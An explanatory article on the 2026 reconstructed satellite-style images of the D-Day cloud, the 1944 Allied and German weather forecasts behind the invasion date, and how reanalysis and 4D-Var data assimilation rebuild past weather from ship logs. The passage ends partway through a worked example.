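# The reconstructed satellite-style images of the D-Day weather

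## What was released in August 2026?

On 27 August 2026, the University of Reading and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that produces global forecasts, released satellite-style images of the cloud over Britain, the English Channel and northern France on D-Day, 6 June 1944. About 160,000 Allied troops crossed the Channel that day and invaded German-occupied Normandy. To make the images, scientists worked out the state of the atmosphere from weather readings that observers recorded in 1944, then processed the result so that the cloud would look roughly as it does from a satellite.

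No real photograph of the D-Day sky from orbit can exist, because the first weather satellite, the American TIROS-1, was launched almost sixteen years later. Penn State's *When Weather Made History*, a lesson from a meteorology course, puts the launch in 1960, and Necker's *Visible radiances in ECMWF’s analysis* dates the first satellite observation from space to 1 April of that year. The Allies did have photographs from aircraft, and according to NASA, their planners studied nearly a million of them to choose the landing beaches. With no satellite image from 1944 available, NASA illustrated its feature on D-Day with one of the Normandy coast from July 2018.

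### The pictures

Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, made the images with ECMWF forecasters, whom the university's *D-Day satellite image shows the storm brave troops dodged* (2026) does not name. Hawkins describes communication and data visualisation as a focus of his work, and his best-known graphic is the "warming stripes", a row of blue and red bars that represent cooler and warmer years. The D-Day images also turn numbers that few people would ever look at into something anyone can read at a glance.

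The main image shows cloud across Britain and much of the Channel. The cloud is thinner or broken over parts of southern England and northern France, leaving the ground partly visible. The university interpreted this as a sky that was still clearing. It referred to "the morning of D-Day" but did not give the hour of the image.

A second graphic shows six pictures from midnight to 3 pm on 6 June, arranged clockwise from the top left. The pictures are three hours apart if they are evenly spaced in time. Several news outlets used another version that covers the globe.

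The university did not say which time zone it meant by "midnight" and "3pm". Meteorologists keep their records in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which for 1944 amounts to Greenwich Mean Time, but the invasion forces used Double British Summer Time, two hours ahead. If the sequence is in UTC, the 6 am picture shows the sky at 8 am by the soldiers' watches, and the last picture shows it at 5 pm. The difference matters for matching a picture to a particular landing. It also matters because Hawkins used the pictures to argue that timing was critical. He said in the release that "a day earlier, or a few hours either way", the weather could have stopped the invasion and changed the outcome of the war.

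Hawkins also said that the images show "how much was riding on a small break in the cloud". This is a claim about cause, and it goes much further than a claim about how the sky looked. Even if the images are accurate in every detail, they do not establish whether the break in the cloud was decisive, because wind and waves also affected whether boats could land, and pictures of cloud do not show them. The wind on the morning of 6 June was about Force 4 from the north-west, according to Meteoroloji Genel Müdürlüğü's *Yeni D-Günü hava koşullarının yeniden canlandırması, askeri başarının ve güvenliğin arkasındaki temel*, the Turkish state weather service's version of an article by the Copernicus Climate Change Service. ECMWF runs that service for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Force 4 is a moderate breeze of 20 to 28 kilometres an hour on the Beaufort scale, which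 sailors and meteorologists use to grade wind from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane).

### What the makers disclosed

In its one-sentence description of the method, the university says the makers fed old weather readings into "a modern weather record called a reanalysis", which fills the gaps between measurements.

A reanalysis is a record of past weather that scientists make by combining old observations with a modern weather model. The model supplies physically consistent estimates where nobody took a reading. A calculation called data assimilation keeps those estimates close to what people measured by blending a short model forecast with the observations. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) describes the result as "maps without gaps". ECMWF's current global reanalysis, ERA5, goes back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 kilometres, and its successor, ERA6, is in production for 2027.

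So the pictures have a respectable pedigree. The release leaves out most of what a meteorologist would ask next, though.

The biggest gap is which reanalysis the team used. On the morning of the release, Hawkins (2026) wrote on Bluesky that the team had made "a new reanalysis for D-Day" and had then made it look somewhat like a satellite picture. This probably means that the team ran a new calculation, perhaps with a newer model, a finer grid or more observations than ERA5 had. But the evidence is one sentence, and "new" is a loose word, so the source could still be ERA5, which already covers June 1944 and which anyone can download. The global version of the picture suggests that the calculation covered the whole Earth, as ERA5 does. ERA6 is another possible source, but neither the release nor the Bluesky post connects the pictures to it.

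The choice of reanalysis matters for the gaps in the cloud that Hawkins stressed. ERA5's grid points are more than ten kilometres apart, so the model can represent a ten-kilometre gap only as partial cloud over a larger area. A finer reanalysis could show smaller gaps, but not necessarily in the right places.

A reanalysis consists of numbers such as temperature, pressure, humidity and the amount of cloud, and the team had to decide how to draw them as white and grey patches over a blue sea. ECMWF has software that computes the reflected sunlight a satellite would record at every grid point of its model, but neither Hawkins nor the university has said whether the team used it. Hawkins said they processed the reanalysis "to look a bit like a satellite image", which could describe that method or a much simpler one in which the thickest cloud gets the brightest white. The sequence begins at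 midnight, when an ordinary satellite photograph would be black, so at least some of the pictures must show something other than the sunlight reflected at that hour.

The release also contains no estimate of error, so a viewer cannot tell which edges of the cloud are based on nearby readings and which come from the model alone. In support of the images, the university cited only one piece of evidence from 1944, the first weather report from the beaches that morning, which it took from the Copernicus Climate Change Service. The report described mainly sunny conditions and a north-westerly wind, which agrees with a clearing sky. However, it covers one stretch of coast at one time, while the main image covers an area many hundreds of kilometres across.

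The release cites no scientific paper on the images. Hawkins's Bluesky post links to a longer piece in his newsletter, Climate Lab Book, about the film and the forecast. Two days later he shared a news article about the images but added no technical detail.

The release and Hawkins's post describe the method as a reanalysis with some processing on top, and neither mentions artificial intelligence. A reader might reasonably suspect that an image generator drew the pictures, partly because on 3 September 2026, a week after they came out, the university announced a separate study in which researchers had an AI model forecast the D-Day storm. The University of Reading's *AI D-Day weather forecast falters under pressure* (2026) cites a paper in the journal *Weather*, with Andrew Charlton-Perez as lead author and Hawkins among the seven authors. That paper is about how well a forecaster could have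 predicted the weather of 5 and 6 June, while the pictures are an attempt to show what the weather was.

ECMWF had already reconstructed the weather of D-Day in 2004, for the sixtieth anniversary of the landings and the retirement of its director David Burridge, who was born in June 1944. ECMWF's *D-Day Analyses* describes that work as background to a second, fuller study in 2014. Adrian Simmons, the ECMWF scientist who wrote the 2014 study, is also an author of the AI paper. Meteoroloji Genel Müdürlüğü reports that most of his findings still hold, despite better methods and newly recovered observations. The August 2026 release mainly gave the public a new way to see a reconstruction, though the reconstruction itself may also be better.

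### A film and a weather replay

The timing of the release was connected to the film *Pressure*, directed by Anthony Maras, which dramatises the 72 hours before the invasion. Andrew Scott plays James Stagg, the chief meteorological adviser, and Brendan Fraser plays General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander. Focus Features released the film, according to Scientific American's *How the success of D-Day hinged on a weather forecast*. It opened in the United States in late May 2026 and was due in British cinemas on 9 September, so the university's description of its pictures as coming out "ahead of the premiere" holds only for Britain. The university made both of its D-Day announcements in the two weeks before the British opening, and both mention the film and its stars.

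Publicity of this kind helps explain the form of the pictures, though it does not make them wrong. A press office timing a release to coincide with a film needs a striking image and a quotable scientist more than a page on error estimates.

ECMWF already had another way to view the D-Day weather. On 11 May, the Copernicus Climate Change Service launched Weather Replay, a web application that uses ERA5 to play back past weather on a three-dimensional globe or a flat map, according to ECMWF's *New C3S application published* (2026). Users can pick any hour from January 1940 to a few days before the present, anywhere in the world, and compare two dates side by side. EU Space's *C3S Weather Replay App lets users explore historical weather conditions* lists layers including temperature, rain and snow, wind speed and gusts, pressure, and conditions higher in the atmosphere. Users can also export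 the data. Copernicus used the application to show 5 and 6 June 1944, with the storm that forced the postponement lying to the west of Britain.

Weather Replay is more useful than the August pictures for examining the weather of D-Day. Its source is known, the application's views show times in UTC, and it includes the wind. Its output is also clearly a weather map, with coloured shading and contour lines, while the more realistic August pictures could be mistaken for photographs.

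### From reconstruction to "satellite images"

The trouble that followed began in the university's own text. The university used the phrase "D-Day satellite image" in its headline and wrote in the opening sentence that "newly built satellite images" had revealed the cloud. It did not explain until the second paragraph that scientists had turned weather records into something that "looks like a satellite photo". Someone who read only the headline would have thought the image was a real satellite photo.

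Some journalists corrected the wording. Gizmodo's *Reconstructed Satellite Images Show How Close D-Day Came to Disaster* begins with the word "Reconstructed" and says the researchers generated what satellite images "might have looked like". Popular Science explained the archival readings and the reanalysis, but then called the results "satellite images" with no qualifier. The rest of the headline of IFLScience's *On June 5, 1944, Meteorologists Made One Of The Most Important Weather* (2026) has the phrase "New Satellite Images", but the picture's caption correctly calls it a reconstruction from weather data.

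*Высадку 160 000 солдат в Нормандии запечатлели из космоса* (Китова, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus, makes the error in full. Its headline begins, in translation, "Landing of 160,000 soldiers in Normandy captured from space", and its opening says that scientists used a satellite image of the moment when the troops crossed the Channel. In fact, the scientists converted weather data from 1944 into a view from space, as the article itself correctly explains a few paragraphs later.

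Descriptions of the pictures also differed. The University of Reading described cloud over much of the Channel and ground that was only partly hidden. Gizmodo wrote in its caption to the six-picture sequence that cloud covered nearly everything except the Channel and the beaches of northern France, and mentioned "cloudless patches" in the text. It also turned Hawkins's remark about how much was at stake into a factual claim that the "surprisingly small break in the clouds" made the landings possible.

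## What weather did the invasion need, and how was the date chosen?

The planners' first requirements were a low tide soon after dawn and a bright moon the night before, followed by suitable weather, including cloud conditions. The tide had to be low because the Germans had put mined obstacles on the beaches, and troops could clear them only while the water was out. Eisenhower explained in 1948, in a passage quoted by Gene Pfeffer of the Warfare History Network, that the convoys were to cross in the dark, the airborne troops were to drop by moonlight, and the ships and bombers were to have about forty minutes of daylight to attack the defences before the first men landed.

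Low water comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so it falls near dawn for only a few days at a time. Those days recur about every two weeks, but only every other set has a full moon. In June 1944 the tide and the moon were both right on 5, 6 and 7 June, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *How a weather forecast made history*. Some accounts start the window on 4 June, since "near dawn" and "full" are imprecise. The tide would be right again from about 19 June, but the nights would be dark. Eisenhower aimed for 5 June, which left two spare days.

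### The weather limits

The planners also wanted what they called "quiet weather". The National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story* gives the limits as winds of 7 to 10 knots on the coast and 13 to 18 knots at sea, visibility of more than three miles, and no more than 30 per cent cloud cover below 8,000 feet. The figure for wind at sea is probably in miles an hour rather than knots. The history blog Lapsed Historian reports the naval limits as Force 3 on shore and Force 4 at sea. Force 3 does mean 7 to 10 knots, but Force 4 means 11 to 16 knots, which is 13 to 18 miles an hour.

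The navy's limits were strict because of the landing craft, which had shallow hulls for running up beaches and blunt bows that opened to let men and vehicles out. In *Sea, Swell and Surf Forecasting for D-Day and Beyond* (2010), Charles Bates, an American officer who forecast waves for the Admiralty in 1944, writes that they behaved like "floating shoe boxes" in waves. He cites the Allied landing near Casablanca in November 1942, where surf that soon reached six feet helped to strand, overturn or sink 64 per cent of the 378 craft on one beachhead within two days.

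Wind mattered to the paratroops as well, since it scatters men as they fall. The bombers could handle more wind than either, but they had to see their targets, and the ships' gunners needed the cloud high enough for observers to see where the shells fell. Pfeffer notes that the airborne forces would have liked some cloud to hide them from the Germans, while the air forces generally wanted clear skies. The army mainly wanted to avoid heavy rain, which would have slowed its vehicles ashore.

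By Bates's account, the fleet needed four days of low seas to assemble, cross, unload and go back for more. Lawrence Hogben, a New Zealander who was one of the Admiralty's two forecasters, recalled in 1994 that the planners had first asked for five fine, calm days. A hundred years of weather records showed there was no hope of that, so they settled for one quiet day followed by three more.

### Odds of 13 to 1 against

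Hogben wrote that the forecasters put the odds at 13 to 1 against the weather meeting the requirements "on any one of these four dates", meaning 5, 6, 19 and 20 June. That is a chance of 1 in 14. Bates gives nearly the same figure, 1 in 13, and credits it to the Met Office's climatologists, but his is the chance of a suitable four-day spell near Normandy in June, with moonlight and a low tide at dawn already included. Hogben's figure can be read in two ways. If each date had a 1 in 14 chance, the chance of at least one suitable date was about one in four if the weather on each date was independent of the others, and lower in practice because neighbouring days tend to have similar weather. If he meant all four dates together, the chance of at least one suitable date was only 7 per cent.

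Neither man gives the calculation, but the general method is clear. Climatologists went through past records and counted how often the weather had stayed within the limits. The result depends heavily on the limits and the records. Pfeffer writes that when Stagg took up his post in November 1943, he found climate data from different periods, analysed by different and sometimes doubtful methods. Each planning group had also set its own limits, so the groups disagreed about the best time and place to land. One of Stagg's first jobs was to get the planners to agree on a single list of limits.

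The odds therefore measured how rarely June weather would meet everyone's requirements, and they are a much weaker guide to how often a landing was possible. Eisenhower went ahead even though the forecast conditions fell outside several of the limits.

### Three teams and one forecast

Three teams, each with two senior forecasters, supplied Stagg with forecasts.

The Met Office team worked at Dunstable, north of London. C. K. M. Douglas had been a pilot in the First World War and knew the weather of Britain and northern France from decades of practice. His colleague Sverre Petterssen was a Norwegian who had headed the meteorology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They drew maps of the current weather, worked out how each weather system was moving, and used measurements from higher in the atmosphere to judge where the winds there would steer it. Douglas thought any forecast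 beyond about two days was speculation.

The US Army Air Forces team, at Bushy Park in south-west London, was much more confident. Irving Krick and Ben Holzman used the analogue method. They searched 40 years of weather charts, sorted by type, for the past situation most like the present one, and assumed that the weather would develop as it had then. Krick believed that this worked for five days ahead. The Met Office's *How our weather advice influenced D-Day and Operation Overlord* says that the method did well in continental climates but was much harder to apply to Britain. The National WWII Museum adds that Krick ignored the upper atmosphere. This is a fair criticism of the method, but by Pfeffer's account the team did analyse three upper levels every six hours and had its own upper-air specialist.

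Hogben and Geoffrey Wolfe made up the Admiralty team, which worked in a bunker in central London. A small section there, which included Bates, turned the agreed wind forecasts into wave forecasts and checked its methods against about 1,100 reports a week from 58 observing stations. Stagg thought that the Admiralty usually followed Dunstable on the weather itself, but it did not do so on 4 June.

All three teams used much the same observations: surface reports from North America, Greenland and the British Isles, balloon soundings from Britain four times a day, reconnaissance flights over the ocean, and reports from two weather ships west of the British Isles. The Allies enciphered these reports by hand to keep them from the Germans, which caused delays and errors. Each team plotted its own charts, so the teams started their forecasts from different pictures of the weather.

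The teams held their discussions over scrambled telephone lines, never in person, and from April onwards they spoke at least once a day. Scientific American says they were kept apart as a precaution against bombing, while Hogben remembered a fear that loud Americans would shout down mild British civil servants. Stagg chaired the calls. He was a geophysicist who had last done military forecasting in Iraq a decade earlier, and the Air Ministry had made him a group captain to give him standing among officers. His deputy, Colonel Donald Yates, was an American pilot and trained meteorologist who also ran the American weather service in Europe. The teams took turns opening the discussion and tried to agree on the positions of the main weather systems and fronts, then on their timing and strength. Stagg wrote up the result as a single forecast, which he and Yates took to Eisenhower.

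ECMWF compares this arrangement to ensemble forecasting, in which forecasters run many slightly different forecasts and use the spread between them to measure uncertainty. The comparison is partly right, since three differing forecasts do show uncertainty, but Stagg's job was to resolve the differences through argument before Eisenhower saw them.

Stagg had to forecast five days ahead because of the operation's timetable. According to minutes of 25 April that Bates reproduces, the decision to go would rest on advice given three days before the landing, orders would follow a day later, and the day before the landing would be the last chance to postpone it. Each Monday, Eisenhower tested the forecasters by having Stagg predict the week's weather as if the invasion were on Thursday. Hogben judged the five-day forecasts "terrible", even in the settled weather of May. But over the same month Stagg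 gave Eisenhower 18 two-day forecasts of suitable weather that were substantially correct, so the final decision would have to rest on forecasts of two days or less.

### The postponement, 3 and 4 June

In the first days of June a string of small depressions stretched from Newfoundland to the north of Scotland. A depression is an area of low pressure that usually brings wind, cloud and rain, and in the northern hemisphere the wind blows anticlockwise around it. Further south, a ridge of high pressure reached from the Azores towards the Bay of Biscay and sheltered the Channel, but it was uncertain whether the ridge would last.

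The Americans expected the high pressure to build again after a brief weakening, and favoured landing on 5 June as planned. Douglas and Petterssen expected a large depression near Scotland to bring strong winds and low cloud to the beaches that day. Early on 3 June Maureen Flavin, who worked at the post office in Blacksod on the west coast of Ireland, reported falling pressure and rising wind. Ireland was neutral but shared its weather reports with the Met Office, which asked her to check the readings.

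When the teams conferred at 7.30 that evening, Double British Summer Time, Dunstable and the Admiralty were against 5 June and the Americans were for it. Stagg and Yates sided with the majority. At 9.30 Stagg told Eisenhower that the weather in the Channel would get worse during 4 June and would not improve until a cold front had passed, perhaps on 7 June. A cold front is the leading edge of a mass of colder air. It often brings low cloud and rain, and clearer air and rising pressure often follow. If Stagg's timing was right, the bad weather would cover nearly the whole window. Eisenhower provisionally postponed the landing.

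The sky was clear and the air was still because high pressure near the Azores still weakly influenced the Channel, Welker, Bieli and colleagues (2014) explain in *The D-Day landing of June 1944*. They also report that the charts for the morning of 3 June were too uncertain to justify a postponement, while those for 6 pm UTC (8 pm by the forces' clocks) left no doubt.

By the 3 am conference on 4 June the Americans had given way. Hogben put this down to new observations, which showed a stormy front heading for the Channel. Bates, who was listening in, adds that Yates later disclosed that he had privately ordered Krick to join the majority. Both explanations may be true, but the second means the forecast Eisenhower heard about an hour later was less unanimous than it sounded. Stagg now expected the cold front 24 to 36 hours earlier than he had the evening before. The weather for 5 June still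 looked too bad, especially for the aircraft Eisenhower was counting on, so he confirmed the postponement. The main body of the fleet was due to sail in two hours, but some ships had already left and had to turn back.

### The decision to go, 4 and 5 June

The forecast changed within hours. HMS *Hoste*, a frigate about 600 nautical miles west of Ireland, was sending a report every three hours, and by noon on 4 June its readings showed pressure rising steadily. At about the same time, stations on Ireland's west coast reported the cold front, which was moving east at 30 knots. At that speed it would cross the Normandy beaches early on 5 June, two days earlier than Stagg had first estimated.

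According to ECMWF's account, two developments lay behind the change. The depression near Scotland was deepening as it passed to the north, so an earlier and stronger clearance was expected in the Channel. The next depression, out in the Atlantic, was slowing down, so its bad weather would arrive later, leaving a gap between the two. Petterssen traced the slowing to the upper atmosphere, where a fairly straight flow from west to east had given way to large waves. In his memoir, a source for *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* (Fleming, 2004), he called this a "sudden and major reorganization of the atmosphere" that confused the forecasters.

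At the 7.30 pm conference on 4 June, the American and Admiralty forecasters favoured landing on 6 June, while Dunstable hesitated. Petterssen remembered that by the end of the day all three teams were in unusually close agreement. The agreed forecast was for a stormy Monday, 5 June, followed by 36 hours of steady improvement. Nobody was sure what would happen after the middle of Wednesday.

The forecast was hard to believe at the time because the wind was rising and rain was falling at Eisenhower's headquarters near Portsmouth. Hogben remembered a fine evening, perhaps because he was in London or because he was writing fifty years later.

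The National WWII Museum's figures for Stagg's three main forecasts can be compared with the original limits, with the wind limits converted to miles an hour:

| | Wanted | For 5 June, given on the evening of 3 June | For 6 June, given on the evening of 4 June | For 6 June, given early on 5 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind (mph) | Up to 18 at sea, 12 on the coast | 13–30, gusts to 39 | 13–24, with 8–18 on the French coast | 15–18 |
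| Cloud cover | At most 3/10 below 8,000 ft | 10/10 | 5/10 | Under 5/10 |
| Cloud base (ft) | No separate limit | 500 at times | 2,500–3,000 | 2,000 |

The forecast for 6 June was far better than the one for 5 June, but it still allowed for too much wind and low cloud. The wave forecasters expected three to four feet off most of the French coast and two to three feet in the south-western part of the bay where the troops would land. After a long discussion, Eisenhower gave a provisional order to go. Otherwise the invasion would probably have had to wait two weeks, with a vast force shut up in its camps and ships and a growing risk that the Germans would learn of the plan.

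Eisenhower met his commanders again shortly after 4 am on 5 June. Rain was beating on the windows, and he later wrote of wind "of almost hurricane proportions" at his camp. Stagg's forecast had improved a little overnight. Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the naval commander, and General Bernard Montgomery, the land commander, were ready to go. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the air commander, thought the conditions borderline or worse. Eisenhower gave the final order, and Ramsay's two task forces had instructions to begin full operations within three hours.

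The forecasters argued for decades about who deserved the credit. Krick wrote in 1954 that the American method had found the "possible" weather for the landing while the British could see none. He left out the postponement, as Petterssen complained. The American team had wanted to land on 5 June, and in 1984 Krick still maintained that a landing that day could have succeeded. Johannessen, a meteorologist who had worked at Dunstable during the invasion, reminded him that the wind in the Channel had reached Force 6 to 7, when Force 4 was enough to swamp landing craft.

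Hogben's team was on the winning side both evenings, but he gave the credit to the committee. He thought that, on their own, the Americans might have sent the fleet out on 5 June and the Met Office might have ruled out 6 June as well. This seems a fair account of the votes, but the reasoning behind them was weaker. In *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, Persson argues from transcripts of the telephone conferences that the weather of 6 June improved for different reasons from the ones the forecasters gave.

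### What the Germans knew

German forecasters were in a worse position to predict the same Atlantic weather, which mostly reached them from the west, across seas and islands that the Allies controlled. The Met Office's *D-Day* quotes Jörg Rapp, library director of the German Weather Service, as saying they had plenty of reports from German-controlled Europe, as well as readings from aircraft and submarines and decrypted Russian data. They had almost nothing from Britain, and the German chart for the morning of 6 June has no observations over the United Kingdom or Ireland.

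The Allies, by contrast, were reading German weather reports, because they had broken the Enigma cipher. Hogben says the decoded readings went onto the same maps as everything else. ECMWF is slightly more cautious, saying that the Met Office had such data "for much of the time" and that none appear on the British chart it examined for 6 June. The German reports filled in the map of Europe but probably did little to show what was coming from the Atlantic. Ships such as *Hoste* and the stations in Ireland were more useful for that.

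Whether the Germans were also reading Allied weather reports is disputed. The Met Office's archivist, Catherine Ross, takes the empty space over Britain on the German charts as a sign that they had not broken the Allied codes. Persson, who studied archived German analyses, found that the forecasters were fairly well informed about the large-scale weather over most of the North Atlantic, "probably thanks to decoded American analyses". Persson inferred the decoding from the quality of the charts. Both findings could be right, because the Americans transmitted coded analyses that showed where the highs and lows were. A German forecaster who had decoded one could have drawn the Atlantic depressions correctly without any readings from British stations. Mass (2026), in *The Real Story of the D-Day Weather Forecast*, also says that the Germans appear to have decoded Allied weather reports, but he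 relies on Persson, so his account is not independent evidence.

The German forecast may have been rather good. According to the American Meteorological Society's summary of Persson's work, the German maps and forecast for 6 June were more realistic than the Allied ones and less hopeful about a break in the weather. Heinz Lettau, a wartime German meteorologist, suggested in a 2002 interview that the Germans had also expected this break. This is hard to reconcile with Hogben's account, in which Lettau, as chief meteorologist to Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, said on 4 June that there would be no invasion in the next fortnight. Perhaps Lettau expected a break but thought it too poor to use. Mass believes that the Germans in general reasoned this way, knowing that conditions would be marginal and assuming that the Allies would want better.

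German commanders also misjudged the tide. They had expected the Allies to come at high tide, with a full moon, good visibility and little wind, according to Business Insider's *Here's The D-Day Weather Prediction That Won World War II*. Rommel wrote on 4 June that the tides in the coming days were "very unfavorable" for a landing and that air reconnaissance had found no sign of one. He then left for Germany, where his wife was about to celebrate her birthday. Over the next two days, strong winds grounded German reconnaissance aircraft, so they did not see the Allied fleet cross the Channel.

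## How can the weather of 1944 be worked out from old records?

At 4 am on 6 June 1944, by the invasion forces' clocks, the crew of the heavy cruiser HMS *Frobisher* went to action stations. The ship was there to bombard the German shore defences, and the first landings on Omaha and Utah beaches were about two and a half hours away. Someone on board also recorded the weather in the deck log, the ship's written record. The entry gives the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the wind as a compass direction and a Beaufort force, and the letter "c" for cloudy.

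ECMWF used this reading in its 2014 study of D-Day and traced how it got from the paper log to the computer. Hersbach explains in *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940* (2023) that ERA5 takes in all available observations, so it probably used the reading too.

### From the deck log to a database

The log is now in the UK National Archives. By early 2006 a joint British and American project had photographed about 260,000 pages of naval logs from 1938 to 1947, according to ICOADS's *UK Royal Navy (RN) WW II Logs and the Marine Data Bank* (2007). ICOADS, the International Comprehensive Ocean-Atmosphere Data Set, is a large collection of weather reports from the sea. The US National Climatic Data Center then converted the handwritten weather readings in the images into numbers that a computer can use. Ambiguous handwriting makes this error-prone, as Teleti explains in *Weather Rescue at Sea*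 (2026), about a project in which volunteers transcribed millions of readings from 19th-century Royal Navy logs.

Some large warships also kept a separate meteorological log. Trained weather officers filled it in using precision instruments, but usually only at 8 am, noon and 6 pm, and they did not normally work in the dark. Ordinary mariners kept the deck logs, using the ship's own instruments. These logs are less accurate, but *Frobisher*'s has a weather report every four hours, day and night, including at 4 am, when a meteorological log would probably have had no entry.

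According to ICOADS, the deck logs contain little or no information about the instruments. This matters most for the barometer, because air pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal (hPa, the same as the millibar on old charts) for every eight metres of height, and a cruiser's barometer could easily be that far above the water.

The next step was to convert the units. Fahrenheit becomes Celsius, a compass point becomes an angle (north-west is 315 degrees), and a Beaufort force becomes a speed in metres per second. Since each force covers a range of speeds, the converted figure looks more precise than the original estimate. Some ships gave pressure in inches of mercury. HMS *Khedive*, for example, recorded 29.5 inches on the morning of D-Day, which is 999.0 hPa. Times also need converting to UTC, so 4 am in *Frobisher*'s log becomes 02 UTC in the database.

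The position was harder to work out because *Frobisher*'s log gives it only three times a day, so whoever prepared the data had to estimate where the ship was at the time of each weather report. The finished record, with a time, a place and a set of values in standard units, then went into ICOADS.

ECMWF's study drew on ICOADS and four other collections. One holds surface pressure readings from around the world. The other three hold upper-air observations and come from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the University of Bern and the ERA-CLIM project, which recovered its own data. Many of the upper-air observations came from pilot balloons, whose drift shows the speed and direction of the wind as they rise. The balloons carry no instruments, so they give no information about humidity. Balloon observations were plentiful over the United States and around Greenland. Over western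 Europe, for the 24 hours from 09 UTC on 4 June, the databases held only three sets of temperatures from aircraft, along with balloon winds from Lisbon and the Azores.

### Blending a forecast with a reading

Readings like these leave most of the atmosphere blank. Data assimilation fills the rest by repeating a cycle:

1. The computer runs a weather model forward a few hours from the last estimate of the atmosphere. The result is the background forecast.
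2. It works out what the background forecast implies for each observation, such as the pressure at *Frobisher*'s position at 02 UTC, and subtracts that from the actual reading.
3. It corrects the forecast towards the readings, by an amount that depends on the expected errors of both. The corrected state is the analysis.
4. The model starts again from the analysis, and its new forecast becomes the background for the next round.

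The last step allows earlier observations to improve the model's estimates for later times and other places. A balloon reading over the east coast of North America on 3 June improves the model's winds there, and as the model runs forward, the improvement moves out over the Atlantic with the weather. By 6 June it may affect the model's weather over the Channel, although nobody took a reading along most of the route. According to *From observations to forecasts* (2026), ECMWF still prepares its daily forecasts this way, though it is also testing an AI model that forecasts directly from observations.

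An invented example with a single number shows how the weighting works. Suppose the background forecast gives a pressure of 1000 hPa at the ship, with an expected error of 2 hPa, and the barometer reads 996 hPa, with an expected error of 1 hPa. The best estimate should lie between the two and closer to the barometer. If the two errors are independent and neither source is systematically too high or too low, the weight on the observation is

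$$K=\frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2}=0.8$$

The analysis therefore moves 80 per cent of the way from the forecast to the reading:

$$1000+0.8\times(996-1000)=996.8\ \text{hPa}$$

Its expected error is $\sqrt{(1-0.8)\times 2^2}$, or about 0.9 hPa. This is slightly smaller than the barometer's error, so even a fairly poor forecast adds some information.

There is another way to get the same answer, and it is the one that works for a whole atmosphere. For any candidate pressure $x$, calculate a penalty for disagreeing with the two sources:

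$$J(x)=\frac{(x-1000)^2}{2\times 2^2}+\frac{(x-996)^2}{2\times 1^2}$$

Keeping the forecast unchanged gives a penalty of 8, because 1000 hPa differs from the barometer reading by four times the expected error. Accepting the barometer's value gives a penalty of 2. The lowest penalty is 1.6, at 996.8 hPa.

A second ship nearby that also read 996 hPa, with the same expected error, would pull the analysis down to 996.4 hPa and cut its expected error to about 0.7 hPa. This holds only if the two barometers' errors are independent. If both barometers were too far above the water and nobody had corrected for the height, the second reading would make the analysis look more certain without making it more accurate.

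### The four-dimensional version

ERA5 uses a method called 4D-Var, short for four-dimensional variational data assimilation. The fourth dimension is time: the method fits the model to all the observations in a 12-hour window at once, each at the moment when somebody made it. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, give the penalty, or cost function, as

$$J(\delta x,\delta\beta)=\tfrac12\,\delta x^{T}B^{-1}\delta x+\tfrac12\,\delta\beta^{T}B_{\beta}^{-1}\delta\beta+\tfrac12\,d^{T}R^{-1}d$$

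where

$$d=y_o-H(x)-b(x,\beta)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $J$ is the cost. The analysis is the state of the atmosphere that makes it as small as possible.
- $x$ is the full list of the model's values at the start of the window, including wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every grid point. $x_b$ is the background forecast of the same values, and $\delta x=x-x_b$ is the correction to it.
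- $y_o$ is the list of all observations in the window, and $d$ is the list of misfits between them and the model.
- $H$ is the observation operator. It runs the model from the start of the window to the time of each observation, interpolates to the right place and computes the quantity that the instrument measured.
- $b$ is the estimated bias of each observation, meaning its systematic error. $\beta$ is a set of adjustable numbers that determine the bias, $\beta_b$ is their value from the previous window, and $\delta\beta=\beta-\beta_b$ is the change.
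- $B$, $B_\beta$ and $R$ are tables of expected errors, known as covariance matrices, for the background, the bias numbers and the observations. The diagonal of each table holds the squared errors, and the other entries describe how strongly the errors in two values go together.
- $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and $-1$ marks the inverse of a matrix, which takes the place of dividing by the squared error in the one-number example.

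As before, the first term penalises departures from the forecast and the last term penalises departures from the observations. Hersbach and colleagues leave out one minor term that suppresses unrealistic waves in the corrections.

The middle term is new, and it lets the calculation estimate and correct for a particular source reading too high or too low. ERA5 applies this kind of correction to surface pressure. The corrections can be large. In ECMWF's 2014 study, the system raised a pressure reading from the battleship HMS *Anson* by 3.7 hPa before using it.

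ERA5's windows run from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC the next day, so *Frobisher*'s 02 UTC reading belongs to the window that began at 21 UTC on 5 June. The background came from a forecast that started at 18 UTC. 4D-Var adjusts the atmosphere at 21 UTC so that, when the model runs forward, its pressure at 02 UTC comes closer to the ship's. The same adjustment takes into account all the other observations up to 09 UTC. The analysis for 02 UTC therefore uses readings taken hours later, which Stagg's forecasters could not have had.

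Finding the minimum directly would take far too much computation, so the computer approaches it in steps. It first finds a correction using a simplified, linear version of the model on a coarse grid, then reruns the full model and repeats the process. ERA5 does this three times, and even the last correction uses a grid spacing of about 79 kilometres. Finer detail in the analysis must come from how the full model responds to features such as a coastline or a front. The observations can therefore shift a whole band of cloud east or west, but they cannot directly create a 30-kilometre hole in it.

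ECMWF excludes types of data that it knows to be poor, and the system rejects any reading that differs too much from the background forecast. During the calculation, it also gives less weight to readings that look doubtful. ERA5 uses wind readings from ships but excludes those from weather stations on land, and this exclusion directly affects the results for 1944.

### How a barometer can change the wind

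The off-diagonal entries in $B$ allow a pressure reading to correct other quantities in other places, because forecast errors are rarely isolated. If the model puts a depression too far west, the pressure, wind and temperature will all be wrong over hundreds of kilometres.

To continue the invented example, take the westerly wind 300 kilometres south of the ship, where nobody has measured anything. Because the wind circles a depression anticlockwise, a lower pressure at the ship than forecast probably means a stronger westerly wind to the south. Suppose the expected error in that wind is 2 metres per second and its correlation with the pressure error is −0.5. The correction to the wind is then

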